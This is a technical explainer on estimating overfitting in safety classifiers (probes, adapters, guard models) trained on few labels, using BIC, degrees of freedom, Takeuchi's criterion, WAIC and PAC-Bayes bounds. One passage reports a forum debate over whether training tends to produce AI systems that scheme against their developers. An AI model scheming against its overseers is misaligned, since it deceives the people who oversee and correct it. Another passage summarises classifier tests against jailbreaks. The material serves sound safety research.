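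*Algebraic Analysis for Singular Statistical Estimation* (Watanabe, 1999) derives the correct complexity penalty for Bayesian model comparison. BIC's derivation subtracts (k/2) · log n from the log-likelihood, where k is the number of parameters and n is the sample size, but for a singular model the correct leading term is λ · log n. 2λ equals k in regular models and is smaller in neural networks. For a · tanh(bx), when the true output is zero, the excess loss near the optimum behaves like a²b², which gives 2λ = 1, so the two parameters count as one. Murfet and colleagues therefore call it a serious mathematical error to reject deep networks because of their BIC.

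Singular models can overfit more than their parameter count suggests, as well as less. Watanabe's λ describes predictions averaged over all plausible parameter values, whereas a deployed classifier normally uses a single fitted set. Murfet and colleagues note that the error of a single fit has a different, generally larger constant. LaMont and Wiggins found deviations in both directions. One of their models, which selects one of several quantities, is more complex than its parameter count implies. Another, whose parameters lie on a cone, has a complexity of about 1 at the cone's tip, regardless of its number of dimensions.

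### Choosing among exact fits

Cover's ambiguity result shows that probes with perfect training scores can disagree about any new transcript. The training method determines which of these probes the team gets. The gradient of the log-loss with respect to w is a sum of the 200 training activations, each multiplied by p(xᵢ) − yᵢ. Each training step therefore adds a combination of these activations to w, so if w starts at 0, it never gains a component perpendicular to all of them. A penalty on the length of w has the same effect, because a perpendicular component would make w longer without improving the fit.

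The probe's score for a new transcript x, apart from the constant, is then

w · x = Σ αᵢ (xᵢ · x)

with one coefficient αᵢ per training transcript. A new transcript scores high if its activations resemble those of harmful training transcripts more than those of harmless ones. The number of activations has no separate role here. The team could include every activation twice, with each copy divided by √2 to keep the inner products the same. This would raise the parameter count from 4,097 to 8,193 and leave every prediction unchanged.

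Adding useful features can even reduce overfitting in a model that already fits its training data exactly. Take an invented case in which 1,000 independent, normally distributed features predict a numerical label. The signal has variance 1, half of it from the first ten features and the rest spread evenly over the other 990, and the noise has variance 0.1. A team fits the first k features to n = 200 examples by least squares and, when many exact fits exist, takes the one with the smallest weights. Let s be the variance explained by the k features in use and v = 1.1 − s the remainder. The expected squared error on new examples is

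v · (n − 1)/(n − k − 1), if k < n − 1

s · (1 − n/k) + v · (k − 1)/(k − n − 1), if k > n + 1

| Features used (k) | Expected squared error on new examples |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.10 |
| 10 | 0.63 |
| 100 | 1.11 |
| 190 | 11.3 |
| 210 | 11.6 |
| 300 | 1.59 |
| 500 | 1.04 |
| 1,000 | 0.93 |

As k grows, the error falls, rises to a peak near k = n and then falls again, a pattern known as double descent. When k is close to 200, there is only about one way to fit the data exactly, and that fit usually needs very large weights to reproduce the noise. With more features, there are many exact fits, and the one with the smallest weights spreads the noise thinly over all the features. More data can also increase the error when it brings n closer to k. With 300 features, going from 200 to 290 examples raises the expected error from 1.59 to 15.1.

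Researchers have seen double descent in image classifiers when they made the networks wider, but mostly after giving random labels to 10 to 20% of the training examples. A penalty on large weights also suppresses the peak in test error, so a team with a well-regularised probe may never see it. The largest model is not always the best. In the invented case, a model using the ten best features did better than one using all 1,000, but the team would have to know which ten to use.

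### Which parameters of a guard model count?

Pretraining a guard model does not use the team's 200 labels. If the team also chose the model without looking at those labels, its frozen weights are a fixed function from text to numbers and add nothing to the optimism. Cover's theorem applies here because it allows any fixed set of functions to turn a pattern into measurements. The number of labellings a linear classifier can fit depends on the number of weights applied to those measurements, not on how complicated the functions are.

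There are two exceptions. If the team tried several pretrained models and kept the one that did best on its labels, it has to allow for that choice as it would for choosing among 128 probes. And if the pretraining data included the transcripts, the frozen weights may have memorised them.

Many teams fine-tune a guard model with an adapter, which leaves a weight matrix W frozen and adds a correction:

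W + BA

For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and an adapter of rank 16, B is 4,096 × 16 and A is 16 × 4,096, so together they have 131,072 adjustable numbers. With two such matrices in each of 32 layers, the total is about 8.4 million.

| What the team adjusts | Parameters | Parameters per label, with 200 labels |
|---|---|---|
| A probe | 4,097 | 20 |
| The model's input, as Balashankar and colleagues did | about 50,000 | 250 |
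| The rank-16 adapter | 8.4 million | 42,000 |
| Every weight of a 7-billion-parameter model | 7 billion | 35 million |

AIC doesn't work even with the right count, 8.4 million, because on 200 examples it ranks any model with more than 138 parameters below coin-flipping.

The adapter is also singular. Training usually starts with B = 0, where A has no effect on the output, just as b has no effect when a = 0. Away from that point, multiplying B by any invertible 16 × 16 matrix and A by its inverse leaves BA unchanged, so 256 of the 131,072 parameters are redundant. This share is negligible, but many more parameters become redundant if the task only needs a correction of lower rank.

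### Probes and larger classifiers on unseen jailbreaks

In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues at Anthropic compared how well classifiers of very different sizes detect prompts seeking help with biological weapons. They trained the classifiers on about 70,000 synthetic prompts. The test data included about 4,000 harmful prompts, disguised in ways that were partly new to the classifiers, and 2,500 successful attacks by red-teamers. The main score was a version of AUC restricted to false positive rates between 0.1% and 10%.

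The smallest candidates were linear probes on the protected model's activations. The next were copies of that model with only the last layer or layers retrained, and the largest were separate language models with every layer trained. The best probes did better than a separate model that takes 2% of the protected model's compute and worse than one that takes 9%. Retraining a single layer did as well as a separate model that takes 25%. Retraining 2, 4, 8 or 16 layers produced no clear trend, and any gain was within the variation between training runs.

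Two of the probes performed very differently despite having the same number of parameters and the same training procedure, which averaged the activations over all tokens. The first probe also averaged them in use, and it did worse than the smallest separate model, which takes 0.6% of the protected model's compute. The second was among the best probes. In use, it scored each token, smoothed the scores along the text and took the highest. The researchers explain that averaging can obscure a short dangerous passage in a long prompt.

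A larger pretrained model may also generalise better than its fit suggests. The models with only a few retrained layers did as well on the test as fully trained models with much lower validation loss. Cunningham and colleagues attribute this to the larger underlying model.

The comparison used 70,000 examples, so it is weak evidence of how the same classifiers would rank after training on 200. The red-teamers also had no access to these classifiers, so they could not look for weaknesses specific to probes.

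In Young's comparison of guard models, the smaller LlamaGuard-3-1B was more accurate than LlamaGuard-3-8B on both the public prompts and the new ones. The two models may differ in more than size, so this doesn't show that the larger model overfitted.

### Does counting functions predict overfitting?

A 2024 dispute on an online forum involved counting possible goals and functions instead of parameters. It began with an argument that training will tend to produce AI systems that scheme against their developers, because far more possible goals lead to scheming than to honesty. Two critics replied that, by the same logic, training should nearly always produce a model that overfits and fails on new data, because far more functions memorise the training data than capture the underlying pattern.

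One example is a network that learns to add four-digit numbers from 992 problems. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible sums, so the number of functions that fit the training data is 19,999 to the power of 99,999,008. Almost all of these functions are wrong on nearly every problem outside the training data, yet networks trained on this task do generalise.

The critics also cited an experiment by Tom Goldstein and colleagues to show that networks can represent functions that fit the training data but generalize badly. Adding a reward for failure on held-out data produced networks with near-perfect training accuracy but less than 53% test accuracy on a two-class task, compared with 98.5% for ordinary training. The critics concluded that counting the functions a network can represent does not predict which one training will find.

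A defender of counting arguments replied that the critics should have counted programs or parameter settings, because many different ones can compute the same function. Suppose each bit of a program is chosen by a coin toss. A function that needs only L specific bits then has a probability of at least 2^(−L), because the remaining bits can be anything. Simple functions are therefore far more probable than elaborate ones, so a count of programs predicts that the model will generalise.

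The critics answered that this way of counting favors short programs by construction, and that nothing shows that neural networks do the same. Another participant argued that the success of today's networks does not show that people were wrong to expect overfitting, because engineers spent years finding training methods that avoid it.

Counting a linear probe's possible weights, instead of the functions it can compute, gives a strong preference for treating similar transcripts alike, which supports the defender on one point. For example, if the activations of two paraphrases have a cosine similarity of 0.99, the angle between them is about 8.1 degrees. A probe can give the paraphrases any of the four possible pairs of labels, and two of those pairs separate them, so counting functions suggests a 50% chance of separation. But if the probe has no constant term and its weight vector points in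 a random direction, the probability is 8.1/180, or 4.5%.

However, that preference comes from the geometry of the activations and helps only if similar activations usually have the same label. The critics are right that counting possibilities predicts very little without a model of the data and the training method.

### When a low count still helps

A low parameter count is useful if the classifier is linear, is trained on many more examples than it has weights, and uses features that the team fixed without looking at the labels. The model with three hand-made features meets these conditions. It can perfectly fit only a tiny fraction of the possible labellings, so its training performance is informative and AIC's correction is reasonable.

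The number of parameters can be a very poor guide to overfitting for other kinds of model. A classifier that flags x whenever sin(ωx) is positive has one parameter, ω. Yet it can reproduce any labelling of the points 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 and so on, because the digits of ω can encode all the labels.

The number of parameters also understates overfitting when features are chosen by how well they match the labels. A probe on 20 activations fixed in advance has 21 weights and less than a 1 in 10³² chance of perfectly separating 200 randomly labelled transcripts. But there are about 7 × 10⁵³ ways to choose 20 activations from 4,096, and on average about 10²¹ of them would separate the random labels.

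## Can an effective number of parameters repair the criteria?

AIC counts all 4,097 of the probe's parameters, although a penalty on large weights leaves most of them little freedom. An obvious repair is to replace the parameter count k with a number that measures how strongly the fit depends on its training labels. This works well for ridge regression, a linear model with such a penalty, but much less well for large neural networks and for models that fit every training label exactly.

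### How far a prediction follows its own label

Keep the 200 training transcripts fixed and imagine collecting their labels again, with fresh noise. In a flexible fit, a change in the label yᵢ pulls the fitted value ŷᵢ along with it. The effective degrees of freedom add up this pull over the training set:

df = (1/σ²) · Σ Cov(yᵢ, ŷᵢ)

where σ² is the variance of the noise in a label. A constant chosen in advance has 0 degrees of freedom, and ordinary least squares with k linearly independent features has exactly k. For labels of 0 and 1, the covariance is the variance of the label times the average rise in ŷᵢ when yᵢ changes from 0 to 1. A team can estimate that rise by flipping one label at a time and refitting.

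The degrees of freedom determine the optimism of the squared error, a result that Patil, Du and Tibshirani (2024), in *Revisiting Optimism and Model Complexity in the Wake of Overparameterized Machine Learning*, attribute to Efron. Let μᵢ be the expected label of transcript i and let y*ᵢ be a new label for the same transcript. The new label is independent of the fit, so

E(y*ᵢ − ŷᵢ)² = σ² + E(ŷᵢ − μᵢ)²

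The training label helped to determine ŷᵢ, which adds a term:

E(yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² = σ² + E(ŷᵢ − μᵢ)² − 2 · Cov(yᵢ, ŷᵢ)

Subtracting the second line from the first and averaging over the n transcripts gives

expected optimism = (2/n) · Σ Cov(yᵢ, ŷᵢ) = 2σ² · df/n

The proof assumes nothing about the fitting procedure, so df also counts choices that k leaves out. Suppose the labels are pure normal noise, and a team searches 200 uncorrelated features, keeps the one that matches the labels best, and fits a single weight to it. Then k is 1, but df is about 9, the average of the largest of 200 squared standard normal values.

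### Ridge regression: 26.4 instead of 4,096

Ridge regression chooses the weights w that minimise

Σ (yᵢ − w · xᵢ)² + λ|w|²

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the team fits its probe this way, without a constant, treating the labels 0 and 1 as numbers. Let the values s be the squared singular values of the 200 × 4,096 table of activations. Each one measures how far the transcripts spread along one direction. Ridge regression multiplies the least-squares fit along that direction by s/(s + λ), so

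df = Σ s/(s + λ)

With 200 transcripts, at most 200 of these values are nonzero. For example, if ten of them are 100, the other 190 are 1, and λ is 10, the ten strong directions contribute 100/110 each, or 9.1 in total, and the 190 weak ones contribute 1/11 each, or 17.3 in total. The effective number of parameters is then 26.4, although the probe has 4,096 weights.

This changes the estimated optimism from 41σ² to 0.26σ². It also makes AIC informative again, because 26.4 is well below the 138 parameters above which no model can beat coin-flipping. (In logistic regression each transcript also carries a weight of p(1 − p), so the sum comes out somewhat different.)

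Efron's formula concerns new labels for old transcripts. For new transcripts, generalised cross-validation uses the same count in a different way:

estimated error = training error / (1 − df/n)²

With 26.4 degrees of freedom and 200 transcripts, a training error of 0.100 becomes 0.133. Patil and colleagues note that this approximation is exact for ridge regression in the limit where the numbers of features and examples grow in proportion. It doesn't require σ² or held-out labels, so the team could score all 128 versions of a ridge probe with one fit each. The best of the 128 scores would still be too low, because the sum of s/(s + λ) is calculated as if the layer and λ were fixed in advance.

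### Exact fits all look alike

An interpolating model reproduces every training label, so ŷᵢ = yᵢ, each covariance is σ², and df = n. A probe with the smallest weights that fit all 200 labels therefore has 200 degrees of freedom, and so does a lookup table that stores the 200 labels and tosses a coin for any other transcript. The probe may still be accurate on new transcripts, where the table does no better than chance.

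The definition can't distinguish the two models because it involves only the old transcripts. When those transcripts are given new labels, both models have an expected squared error of 2σ², half from the noise they memorised and half from the noise in the new labels. As Patil and colleagues point out, an interpolating model can approach the best possible error on new inputs as the data grow, while its excess error on the old inputs stays at σ². Generalised cross-validation also fails, because it divides zero by zero. AIC would still rank every interpolating probe below coin-flipping, since 200 degrees of freedom exceed the limit of 138.

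### Counting parameters on new inputs

Patil and colleagues therefore redefine the count using new inputs. Their yardstick is ordinary least squares with d normally distributed features and a truly linear relationship. Its training error is σ²(1 − d/n) on average, and its error on new inputs is σ²(1 + d/(n − d − 1)), so its optimism is

σ² · [d/n + d/(n − d − 1)]

The random-X degrees of freedom of any other model are the value of d at which this yardstick has the same optimism as that model, where "random-X" means that the test inputs are new random draws. This value lies between 0 and n − 1. An "intrinsic" version trains and tests the model on pure noise, which separates its tendency to overfit from its failure to capture the pattern.

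The main illustration is a regression on n = 100 examples with between 1 and 300 features. When many exact fits exist, it uses the one with the smallest weights. The error on new inputs shows double descent. Beyond 100 features, the classical count stays at 100, but the intrinsic count falls as features are added. The model that predicted best had more features than examples and a fairly low random-X count.

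Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2023), in *A U-turn on Double Descent*, start from the fact that many methods predict with a weighted sum of training labels, Σ sᵢ(x) · yᵢ. Small, evenly spread weights average out the noise in the labels. Their effective number of parameters is

p = n · (average of Σ sᵢ(x)² over the chosen inputs)

A nearest-neighbour method that averages m labels has p = n/m. On the training inputs, an interpolating linear regression puts a weight of 1 on each example's own label and 0 on the rest, so p = n. Its p can be much smaller on unseen inputs. Curth and colleagues reran well-known double-descent experiments with decision trees, boosting and linear regression, mainly on 10,000 images of handwritten digits. When they plotted test error against p measured on unseen inputs, the curves returned to the traditional U shape.

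Both measures can be calculated for the invented regression in the previous section, with n = 200 examples and up to 1,000 features:

| Features | Expected squared error | Classical df | Intrinsic random-X df | Effective parameters on unseen inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.63 | 10 | 10 | 11 |
| 100 | 1.11 | 100 | 100 | 202 |
| 210 | 11.6 | 200 | 190 | 4,444 |
| 300 | 1.59 | 200 | 139 | 404 |
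| 500 | 1.04 | 200 | 106 | 134 |
| 1,000 | 0.93 | 200 | 89 | 50 |

On the random-X scale, the fit with 500 features is about as complex as an ordinary regression with 106, and its error is close to that of the regression with 100. But the count cannot keep falling, because an interpolating model trained on pure noise has no training error and an error of at least σ² on new examples, so its intrinsic count is at least 76 when n = 200.

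A model with fewer effective parameters does not necessarily predict better. In one of the simulations by Patil and colleagues, with 200 examples and 100 features, the best ridge regression predicted more accurately than the best nearest-neighbour method but had many more degrees of freedom. On data designed to suit random forests, the forests predicted more accurately than both methods, again with many more degrees of freedom.

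The random-X count also can't replace a test. To calculate it, Patil and colleagues first estimate the error on new inputs, for instance by cross-validation, and then subtract the training error. By then the team already has the error estimate it wanted, though the count can help explain why a large model predicts well. The calculation also needs σ², which they admit is at least as hard to estimate, and they suggest using the error of the best available model instead. This substitution can change the count a great deal. For the regression with 1,000 features trained on the real labels, the count is 178 with the true noise variance of 0.1, but 98 with the ten-feature model's error of 0.63.

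The intrinsic count and the measure by Curth and colleagues are easier to calculate for a linear probe, because the weights sᵢ(x) depend only on the activations. A team with 200 labelled transcripts and thousands of unlabelled ones could compute both. The two measures would show how much the probe amplifies noise in its labels, but not whether it has learned to recognise harm. Neither paper tested its measure on a language-model classifier. Patil and colleagues worked with squared error and left classification to future research, while Curth and colleagues left out deep networks.

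### Takeuchi's criterion on neural networks

Takeuchi's criterion replaces k with trace(H⁻¹C), where H is the curvature of the loss and C measures how much the slope of the loss varies between examples. Thomas, Pedregosa and colleagues (2020), in *On the interplay between noise and curvature*, argued that the criterion should predict the gap between training and test loss better than curvature alone. Curvature measures how sensitive the loss is to a shift in the parameters, but the size of the shift depends on the noise, which C measures. They knew of no earlier test of the criterion on deep networks.

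In a trained network, most eigenvalues of H are close to zero, so H has no usable inverse. Thomas and colleagues dropped every eigenvalue below a set fraction of the largest. Damping instead adds a constant λ to every eigenvalue. The count can depend heavily on the cut-off or λ chosen. Suppose C equals H and the eigenvalues are those of the ridge example, with ten equal to 100 and 190 equal to 1. A cut-off at 2% of the largest eigenvalue gives a count of 10, and one at 0.5% gives 200. Damping reproduces the ridge formula, so the count is 26 if λ is 10, 105 if λ is 1 and 183 if λ is 0.1. Damping is reasonable if λ is the penalty used in training, but a λ added only to make the inversion work is arbitrary.

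A much larger test followed in February 2026. Naganuma, Suzuki and colleagues (2026), in *Takeuchi's Information Criteria as a Generalization Measure for Deep Neural Networks*, trained more than 5,000 networks with 12 architectures on four image data sets. They expected the criterion to work near the neural-tangent-kernel regime. In this regime a network is so wide that its parameters θ hardly move from their starting values θ₀, and its output is nearly linear in the change:

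f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀) · (θ − θ₀)

The network then behaves like a linear model whose features are its gradients at the start of training. The kernel is the inner product of the gradients for two inputs, ∇f(x; θ₀) · ∇f(x′; θ₀), and it stays almost constant throughout training.

Naganuma and colleagues argue that training in this regime has a single optimum, so the conditions for Takeuchi's criterion hold. But a linear model with more parameters than examples, such as the team's probe, still has directions along which its training loss is flat. Because of this gap in the argument, the paper's experiments are better evidence than its theory.

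The exact calculation was infeasible for all but tiny networks. Naganuma and colleagues estimated that it would need nearly 200 terabytes of memory for ResNet-8, a small image classifier. Their figures imply about 4.9 million parameters, and two matrices with that many rows and columns, at four bytes per entry, take up about 190 terabytes. The researchers therefore used approximations. The least computationally demanding one divides the trace of C by the trace of a matrix that equals H in common networks. This ratio is generally far smaller than the full criterion, so it can rank networks by their expected gap but cannot estimate the size of that gap.

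The table shows how well the ratio ranked differently trained versions of the same network. A rank correlation of 1 means the ratio put them in exactly the right order.

| Network | Images | Parameters per example | Rank correlation with the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-layer | Shrunken handwritten digits | 0.02 | −0.63 |
| 3-layer linear, with skip connections | Shrunken handwritten digits | 0.02 | 0.93 |
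| 2-layer | Shrunken handwritten digits | 0.09 | −0.46 |
| 6-layer | Handwritten digits | 2.5 | 0.88 |
| ResNet-8 | Photographs in 10 classes | 123 | 0.91 |
| VGG-16 | Photographs in 10 classes | 3,358 | 0.90 |

Naganuma and colleagues use the number of parameters per example as a rough indicator of closeness to the kernel regime. The ratio tracked the gap when this number was high, but when it was low the correlation was usually weak or even negative, except in a linear network with skip connections, which carry a layer's input past that layer. The approximation did not cause these failures, because even the exact criterion (with the trace-matched matrix in place of H) had a rank correlation of −0.62 for the 3-layer network in the first row.

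Two further experiments support the indicator. Cutting the training set of a 3-layer linear network to a twentieth raised the correlation from 0.28 to 0.81. Widening a 3-layer skip-connection network until it had about 14 parameters per example raised the correlation from −0.19 to 0.83.

A guard model with seven billion parameters and 200 labels has 35 million parameters per label, which makes it an ideal candidate by this indicator. But Naganuma and colleagues warn that a high ratio is not enough, because the kernel must also stay nearly constant during training. They did not measure whether it did. They also left out batch normalisation and data augmentation, two standard training techniques, because these could move a network away from the kernel regime. All their networks classified images, and even their smallest training set was more than ten times the size of the team's.

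Their penalty also came from validation data, and a team that has labelled validation examples can measure the loss on them directly, without any matrices. Naganuma and colleagues reply that the criterion can be steadier than a validation loss. They compared the two in a search for good training settings for ResNet-8, using an algorithm that stops unpromising runs early. The search kept the run that would have finished best when it used the criterion, and the one that would have finished third when it used the validation loss. This result comes from a single search, reported in a revised version of a manuscript that the ICLR 2022 conference did not accept.

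### The learning coefficient, WBIC and WAIC

Outside the kernel regime, neural networks are singular. Watanabe's theory then replaces k/2 in BIC's derivation with the learning coefficient λ (unrelated to the ridge penalty, which is also written λ). This coefficient describes how quickly the set of parameter values with expected loss within ε of its minimum shrinks as ε decreases. The set's volume is roughly proportional to ε^λ, apart from logarithmic factors.

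In a regular model, the set is a small ellipsoid with volume proportional to ε^(k/2), so λ = k/2. In the earlier case of a · tanh(bx), the excess loss behaves like a²b² and λ is 1/2. If a and b range from −1 to 1 and ε is 0.0001, a²b² is below ε in 5.6% of the square, whereas a² + b² is below ε in only 0.008%. Good settings take up much more of the square in the singular model, so the penalty for its two parameters is smaller.

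Nobody can derive λ by hand for a guard model. WBIC, the widely applicable Bayesian information criterion, avoids the derivation by sampling. The user draws parameter values with probability proportional to the prior times the likelihood raised to the power β = 1/log n, and averages the total training log-loss over the draws:

WBIC = average of −log L(θ)

In a regular model with plenty of data, each parameter raises this average by 1/(2β), or half of log n. WBIC then equals half of BIC. In a singular model, the total increase is about λ · log n, and the sampled average includes this increase even when λ is unknown.

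WBIC estimates how probable the labels are under a model. WAIC, the widely applicable information criterion, estimates the log-loss on new examples instead, and uses draws from the ordinary posterior distribution (β = 1):

WAIC = −(1/n) · Σ log E[p(yᵢ | xᵢ, θ)] + (1/n) · Σ Var[log p(yᵢ | xᵢ, θ)]

The averages and variances are over the draws of θ. The left-hand sum is the training log-loss of the averaged prediction, and the variances replace the parameter count. If half the draws give a transcript's correct label a probability of 0.5 and half give it 0.9, that transcript adds 0.086 to the count. If all the draws agree, it adds nothing. In a regular, correct model with enough data, the variances add up to about k.

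The learning coefficient doesn't solve the probe's problem, because it leads to a penalty equivalent to BIC's. Logistic regression is regular once it has enough data, so the probe's λ is k/2 = 2,048.5, and λ · log n for 200 transcripts is about 10,850. BIC's penalty is twice that only because BIC uses twice the log-loss.

WAIC is easy to compute for the probe, since sampling 4,097 weights takes little computing power. But the 200 transcripts leave at least 3,897 directions undetermined, and the draws in those directions come entirely from the prior. Moving the weights along such a direction changes the prediction for a new transcript without changing any training prediction, so it adds nothing to the variances. WAIC also describes the average prediction of many sampled probes, whereas the team plans to deploy only one.

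For guard models, the main obstacle is the amount of computation required. Naganuma and colleagues consider WAIC theoretically better suited than Takeuchi's criterion to networks outside the kernel regime, but they say the sampling takes a prohibitive amount of computation for large networks. They point to a method by Okuno and Yano (2023) that approximates the variances using only gradients, and to a local learning coefficient by Lau and colleagues (2025) that applies to the particular minimum reached in training. They mention no test of either on a language-model safety classifier.

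### Scoring models that fit every label

The interpolating information criterion (2023) is meant for models that have more parameters than training examples and fit those examples exactly. Like BIC, it is based on the evidence, which is the probability of the labels averaged over a prior. The linear case shows how such a score can avoid counting parameters.

Suppose the labels are exactly w · xᵢ, and the prior gives each weight an independent normal distribution with mean 0 and variance τ². The labels are then jointly normal with covariance τ²K, where K is the 200 × 200 table of inner products between transcripts. Let ŵ be the exact fit with the smallest weights. Minus twice the log of the evidence is

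n · log(2πτ²) + log det K + |ŵ|²/τ²

Choosing the τ² that makes the labels most probable, |ŵ|²/n, and dropping constants leaves

score = n · log|ŵ|² + log det K

A lower score is better. The formula does not include the number of weights, and rescaling all the activations does not change the score, because its two terms change by equal and opposite amounts. Unlike the classical degrees of freedom, the score also distinguishes one exact fit from another. If fitting shuffled labels takes weights with 50 times the squared length that the real labels need, the score for the shuffled labels is 200 · log 50, or 782 points, worse on the same activations.

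For the probe, this formula requires one exact fit and the determinant of a small matrix. The team could use it to compare layers without holding out any transcripts. A fine-tuned guard model is not linear in its parameters, so the formula would apply only near the kernel regime, with gradients in place of activations.

The score depends on the prior, which here treats all 4,096 activations as equally likely to matter. It also assumes the labels contain no noise. If two annotators gave opposite labels to nearly identical transcripts, the exact fit would need very large weights, and a layer that represents harm well could score badly because of that one pair. Even with perfect labels, a score in log-probability units does not convert into a false positive rate.

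## Can a generalisation bound replace a test set?

An estimate such as a cross-validation score can come out too low as easily as too high. A generalisation bound is an upper limit on a classifier's true error, calculated from the examples that trained it:

R(f) ≤ R̂(f) + margin, with probability at least 1 − δ

Here R̂(f) is the training error, and the probability is over the random draw of the training examples. The team could train its probe on every transcript and still get a guarantee for the probe it deploys. But training picks a classifier because it fits the data, so the margin has to cover every classifier that training could have picked. The resulting bound can be correct but too loose to be useful, such as an upper limit of 90% on the error of a classifier that is wrong 3% of the time. A bound is called vacuous if it is no lower than the error rate of guessing, which is 50% on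 a balanced two-class task.

### The VC bound

The VC dimension of a set of classifiers is the largest number of points that the set can label in every possible way. By Cover's theorem it is 4,097 for the probe, the same as the parameter count, but the two can differ. The set of classifiers based on sin(ωx), for example, has one parameter but an infinite VC dimension.

The classical bound holds for all classifiers in the set at once:

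R(f) ≤ R̂(f) + √((8/n) · ln(4S/δ))

where S is the largest number of ways in which the set can label 2n points. With n = 200, S counts labellings of 400 points, and a set with a VC dimension of 400 or more can produce all 2⁴⁰⁰ of them. At 95% confidence the margin is then 336 percentage points, for the probe and for a seven-billion-parameter guard model alike. Getting the probe's margin down to 50 points would take about 930,000 transcripts. Even the model with three hand-made features, whose VC dimension is 4, has a margin of 92 points.

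Later versions of the VC bound have smaller constants, but none gives a useful margin for the probe. A VC bound must hold for every data source, including one that labels transcripts by coin toss. The probe would fit 200 such labels perfectly and be wrong on half of all new transcripts, so any valid VC margin for it must be at least 50 points.

### Unequal shares for different prompts

A prompted judge is easier to bound, because its prompts form a countable set. Suppose a team picks the judge's prompt by its score on 200 labelled transcripts. The union bound for 128 probes gave every candidate an equal share of the permitted failure probability δ. The Occam bound allows unequal shares. Before looking at the data, the team gives each prompt h a weight P(h), with all the weights adding up to at most 1, and allots it the share P(h) · δ. Setting Hoeffding's limit for a single prompt, e^(−2nε²),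 equal to that share and solving for the margin ε gives

R(h) ≤ R̂(h) + √((ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / (2n))

The shares add up to at most δ, so the bound holds for all prompts at once, however the team searches among them. Badly chosen weights widen the margin but do not invalidate it.

The table gives the margins for 200 transcripts at 95% confidence. The right-hand column uses exact binomial limits instead of Hoeffding's bound, for the case where the chosen prompt misclassifies 6 of the 200.

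| Possible prompts | ln(1/P(h)) | Margin | Upper limit on the error, exact version |
|---|---|---|---|
| One, fixed in advance | 0 | 8.7 points | 5.8% |
| 20, equally weighted | 3.0 | 12.2 points | 8.1% |
| Any text, weighted by a language model that gives the chosen prompt 100 nats | 100 | 51 points | 47% |
| Any 50 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000, equally weighted | 576 | 120 points | 96% |

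Choosing among 20 prompts therefore adds little to the bound. Treating all 50-token strings as equally likely makes the bound useless, because almost all of them are gibberish. A better weight for each prompt is the probability that a language model gives to its text. A penalty of 100 nats (units of the natural logarithm) corresponds to a probability of e^(−100). For a 50-token prompt, that is 2 nats per token, or a typical probability of about 14% for each token.

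*On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* (2026) proves that a prompt's performance carries over to new data if the examples greatly outnumber the prompt's tokens, but may not if the two numbers are comparable.

### Prior, posterior and divergence

The Occam bound can't handle continuous weights, since any exact setting of them has probability zero. PAC-Bayes bounds get round this by judging a distribution of classifiers instead of a single one. (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct".) In McAllester's version from 1999, with probability at least 1 − δ and for all Q at once,

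R(Q) ≤ R̂(Q) + √((KL(Q‖P) + ln(n/δ) + 2) / (2n − 1))

The prior P is a distribution over classifiers that the team fixes before seeing the data. The posterior Q is any distribution the team chooses afterwards, and it need not follow from P by Bayes' rule. R(Q) and R̂(Q) are the average true and training errors of classifiers drawn from Q. The divergence KL(Q‖P) is the average of ln(Q/P) over those draws, and it measures how far Q is from P. If Q puts all its weight on one prompt h, the divergence is ln(1/P(h)) and the result is nearly the Occam bound.

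For the probe without its constant term, let P be a standard normal distribution over weight vectors, and let Q be the same distribution centred at c · w, where w is the trained weight vector scaled to length 1. The divergence is then c²/2, whatever the number of weights. A draw from Q gives transcript x a score with mean c(w · x) and standard deviation |x|, so it rarely misclassifies x if w classifies x correctly and c times the cosine between w and x is large in magnitude.

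Suppose all 200 training transcripts lie on the correct side with a cosine of at least 0.5. With c = 4, random draws misclassify at most 2.3% of them, the divergence is 8, and the bound on the draws' error is 24%. Whenever the trained probe is wrong about a transcript, at least half the draws are wrong too, so the trained probe's error is at most 47%. If the cosines are only 0.1, no choice of c brings the bound below 50%, even for the random draws. If the labels were assigned by coin toss, the cosines could be at most about 0.07. This bound therefore depends on how clearly the activations separate the classes, and not on the figure of 4,097.

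### Bounds for prompts in practice

Akinwande, Jiang and colleagues (*Understanding prompt engineering may not require rethinking generalization*, 2023) applied these bounds to CLIP, a model that classifies an image by comparing it with a short text prompt for each class. They searched for the prompts token by token and took the prior from LLaMA-7B. With large training sets, the bounds were unusually tight. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, the test error was 2.8% and the bound was 6.3%. On ImageNet, handwritten prompts had a test error of 25.6% and a bound of 31.9%.

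They also tried 20 images per class, which for CIFAR-10 makes 200 examples:

| | Training error | Test error | PAC-Bayes bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searched prompts | 2.0% | 13.8% | 63.4% |
| Linear probe on CLIP's features | 0% | 3.8% | 259% |

Random guessing among ten classes gives an error of 90%. The bound for the prompts is below that, but the bound for the probe is not, which makes it vacuous. The probe still made far fewer errors, so a team that chose the classifier with the lower bound would have picked the worse one.

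In *Prompts Generalize with Low Data*, Madras, Safyan and Zhang (2025) studied a task closer to safety classification. They optimised prompts with which Gemini 2.0 Flash detects hate speech, using at most 160 examples per prompt. Their prior was a language model given a sentence describing the task. Optimising the bound produced the prompt "Is this hate speech?", whose complexity under this prior was only 17.4 nats. Its training error was 13.1%, its test error 11.2% and its reported 90% bound 46.8%. A longer prompt, optimised for accuracy alone, had a lower training error (8.7%) but a higher test error (14.1%) and a vacuous bound. The confidence intervals of all the test errors overlap, so this is weak evidence that optimising the bound produces better prompts.

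The 46.8% is also hard to reproduce. The formula in Madras and colleagues' paper gives about 61% for these inputs, while the simpler Occam bound gives 38%. All three bounds are far above the measured error.

### Counting the bits in a fine-tuned model

A computer stores any trained model as a finite string of bits, so the Occam bound applies to neural networks too. If P(h) halves with every extra bit of description, each bit adds ln 2, or 0.69 nats, to the bound's ln(1/P(h)) term. With 200 labels and a permitted margin of 20 points, the description can be at most about 19 bits long. The rank-16 adapter in the earlier example has 8.4 million parameters, which would take about 134 million bits to store at 16 bits per parameter.

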